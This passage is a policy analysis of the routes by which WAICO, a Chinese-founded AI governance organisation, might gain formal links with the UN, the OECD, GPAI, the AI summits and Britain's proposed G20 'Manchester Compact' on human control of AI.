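Two organisations that China helped to found have gone through this process. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank opened in January 2016 and became an observer at the UN General Assembly in December 2018. The United States had urged its allies not to join the bank, but the Assembly granted the status without a vote.

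The bank's most useful links came earlier, through joint projects. In April 2016 it agreed with the World Bank on how to finance projects together, and three of its first four projects that year had money from other development institutions. These projects gave the new bank experienced partners and made it work with their rules, which a seat in the General Assembly could not do.

The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), founded in 2001, became an observer at the UN in December 2004. In April 2010, the SCO and UN secretariats signed a declaration on cooperation. Observer status probably made that agreement easier to reach, but the UN gained no say over the SCO's policies.

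The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business association, was admitted to the UN General Assembly as an exception in 2016. In *A seat for business at the UN General Assembly*, the ICC writes that it has used its seat to represent more than 45 million businesses. This is evidence that the ICC has access, but not that it has changed any decisions. WAICO's members already have seats in the Assembly, so WAICO would mainly gain recognition and a simpler way into UN meetings.

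### A relationship agreement

A relationship agreement would give WAICO and the UN continuing commitments. WAICO's Council would authorise talks, officials would negotiate a text, and the Council and the General Assembly would approve it. The Assembly can normally approve such an agreement by majority vote, so the United States could not block it alone.

Magliveras describes no article that requires WAICO to seek such an agreement. By contrast, the founding statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) authorised its board to make one with the UN. The statute took effect in July 1957 and the agreement followed quickly, in November, partly because governments had adopted the statute at a UN conference and had settled the agency's place beside the UN before it opened. China prepared WAICO's founding agreement outside the UN, so WAICO's place beside the UN is still unsettled.

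The IAEA kept its own members, budget and board. It reports to the General Assembly every year and can report serious matters to the Security Council. In February 2006 its board reported Iran's nuclear programme to the Council, which imposed sanctions that December. The board had reported North Korea in 1993, but the country still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Reporting to the Council can bring a problem to governments with the power to act, but it cannot ensure that they agree or that their measures work.

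WAICO has no inspectors, so it would have nothing comparable to report. Ordinary clauses on exchanging work plans, attending meetings and consulting before starting a new programme would be more useful for WAICO. They would matter most if they applied to technical standards, where WAICO and the UN are most likely to conflict.

Agreements can also give one organisation a role within another. Under a 1949 agreement, an older health organisation in the Americas became the regional office of the WHO, the UN's health agency, while remaining a separate body. In theory, the UN could ask WAICO to run a training programme on its behalf. But the UN would need to be sure the courses were open to non-members and did not promote one country's products.

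Governments can consider such questions before an organisation opens. UNCITRAL is doing so for a planned advisory centre on investment disputes. One of its background papers closely links the centre's privileges and immunities to its legal status, and another sets out the draft rules on the centre's powers and host country. WAICO's members could still discuss a UN agreement while they write the organisation's first rules, when changes are easiest.

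### Specialised-agency status

WAICO would be most closely linked to the UN if it became a specialised agency, like UNESCO or the ITU. Article 57 of the UN Charter reserves this status for organisations that governments have created by agreement and that have "wide international responsibilities" in economic, social and related fields. Under Article 63, the Economic and Social Council, a UN body of 54 governments, negotiates the terms, and the General Assembly must approve them. WAICO's own Council would also have to agree.

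Becoming a UN specialised agency can take decades. The World Tourism Organization signed a cooperation agreement with the UN in 1977 and became a specialised agency in 2003. The United States was not a member of the organization at the time, so American membership is not a condition for becoming one.

If WAICO became a specialised agency, it would qualify for the Global Dialogue without a separate request. The Economic and Social Council could recommend ways to coordinate its work with other agencies', and the General Assembly could examine its administrative budget. WAICO's members would still take its decisions, but UN scrutiny would make it harder to run programmes that merely copied the ITU's or UNESCO's.

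This is unlikely to happen soon. Neither the United States nor any EU country has joined WAICO, which weakens any claim it might make to wide responsibilities. Agencies that already work on AI would have reason to worry about their mandates and funding. China would also gain little from opening negotiations in New York, which it can avoid by keeping WAICO separate.

A relationship agreement would bring most of the practical benefits with fewer political obstacles, but even that may take time. The International Organization for Migration became a General Assembly observer in 1992 and got its relationship agreement only in 2016.

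### Channels to the OECD

China has worked with the OECD since 1995 and has been one of its five "Key Partners" since 2007, along with Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa. All five except India have signed the WAICO agreement. Key Partners can take part in some of the OECD's work but have no vote in its Council.

The OECD has several channels for working with China. Its committees can invite partner governments to meetings, and since 2015 China has belonged to the OECD Development Centre, a development policy forum open to non-members. Tax is the strongest example of what such cooperation can achieve. At the G20's request, the OECD led talks on rules to stop companies from shifting profits to low-tax countries, and China took part on an equal footing with OECD members. In October 2021, China was among 136 countries and territories that backed a 15% minimum corporate tax.

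These channels are for China's government, not for WAICO. The OECD's founding convention also lets the OECD establish relations with other organisations and invite them to take part in its activities. The OECD Council sets the terms, normally with the agreement of all members, so the United States could block a formal link. WAICO could offer the OECD observer status, but the OECD's members would have to decide whether to accept.

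GPAI may be easier to approach, because it can admit WAICO as an observer and three WAICO founders are already members. GPAI's planned policy toolkit would also give the two staffs a practical subject to discuss. But GPAI decides by consensus, so an American objection could block this route too.

Neither WAICO's founders nor the OECD appear to have publicly proposed contact between the two organisations. They may not need an agreement to begin, because WAICO's staff can already use the OECD's incident definitions and policy database, much as the UN Panel used OECD data. If WAICO's staff used the same definitions, governments in both organisations could later compare their incident records.

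### Invitations to the AI summits

The summits are the simplest formal route, because WAICO would need only an invitation. Hosts have invited international organisations from the start, including the UN and the OECD at Bletchley Park.

Switzerland will decide whether to invite WAICO to the 2027 summit, and the United Arab Emirates will decide for 2028. Neither appears to have announced a decision. No other government can veto a guest, though a powerful one could threaten to stay away. Switzerland wants developing countries to participate fully, which is an argument for inviting WAICO, but it also needs the United States and the leading American companies to attend.

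An invitation to an AI summit would let WAICO present its training plans to non-member governments and companies. It would not create a lasting link, because the next host could leave WAICO out. WAICO would gain more by using the summit to arrange something that continued afterwards, such as regular contact with the network of AI safety institutes.

### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI could soon improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office said Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and the beneficial use of AI.

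The G20 would bring the United States and several EU members together with China and four other WAICO founders. But it has no permanent secretariat, and because it decides by consensus, any of these governments could weaken the text of an agreement.

Human control is a promising place to start. Fu told diplomats in July that Xi's plan for AI governance included keeping AI secure and under human control, which is close to Burnham's central demand. The American government might also accept a text on human control if it is as voluntary as the New Delhi Declaration.

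Agreeing on incident reporting and independent checks will be harder, because governments would have to decide what companies must disclose, who receives the reports and who may examine a model. Everyone could support a general promise without settling these questions.

WAICO has no assigned part in the proposal. Britain could invite it to G20 meetings, and China could ask for it to help carry out the compact. But the G20 has often given technical work to the OECD, which already has the tools for this job. If the G20 gave it this work too, the compact could strengthen the OECD's position and leave WAICO's members to take part only through their own governments. A fairer arrangement would let both organisations collect reports in the same format, so that a government could use whichever organisation it trusted.

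### Undecided questions

| Question | Position in early December 2026 | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Will the bodies share incident reports? | The OECD collects news reports of incidents, but no common reporting duty exists | The text of the Manchester Compact, if G20 governments agree on one |
| Will they recognise each other's tests of AI systems? | The network of AI safety institutes compares methods, and WAICO has no testing rules | The supplier requirements for WAICO's matching platform |
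| Who will provide which training? | UN agencies, China and others offer similar courses, with no agreed division | WAICO's first work programme, compared with the UN's map of its own courses |
| Will WAICO take part in joint scientific work? | It has no known plan for an assessment of its own | A memorandum with the UN Panel's secretariat, or a contribution to the Panel's next report, which DENIC expects in April 2027 |
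| Will WAICO attend the Global Dialogue? | It has no observer status at the General Assembly | The list of participants for the meeting of 3–4 May 2027 |
| Will WAICO seek a formal place at the UN? | No request is on public record | The General Assembly's agenda for the session that opens in September 2027 |
| Will WAICO and the OECD begin formal contact? | Neither side appears to have proposed it | The WAICO Council's first decisions on observers, or a GPAI decision to admit WAICO as one |
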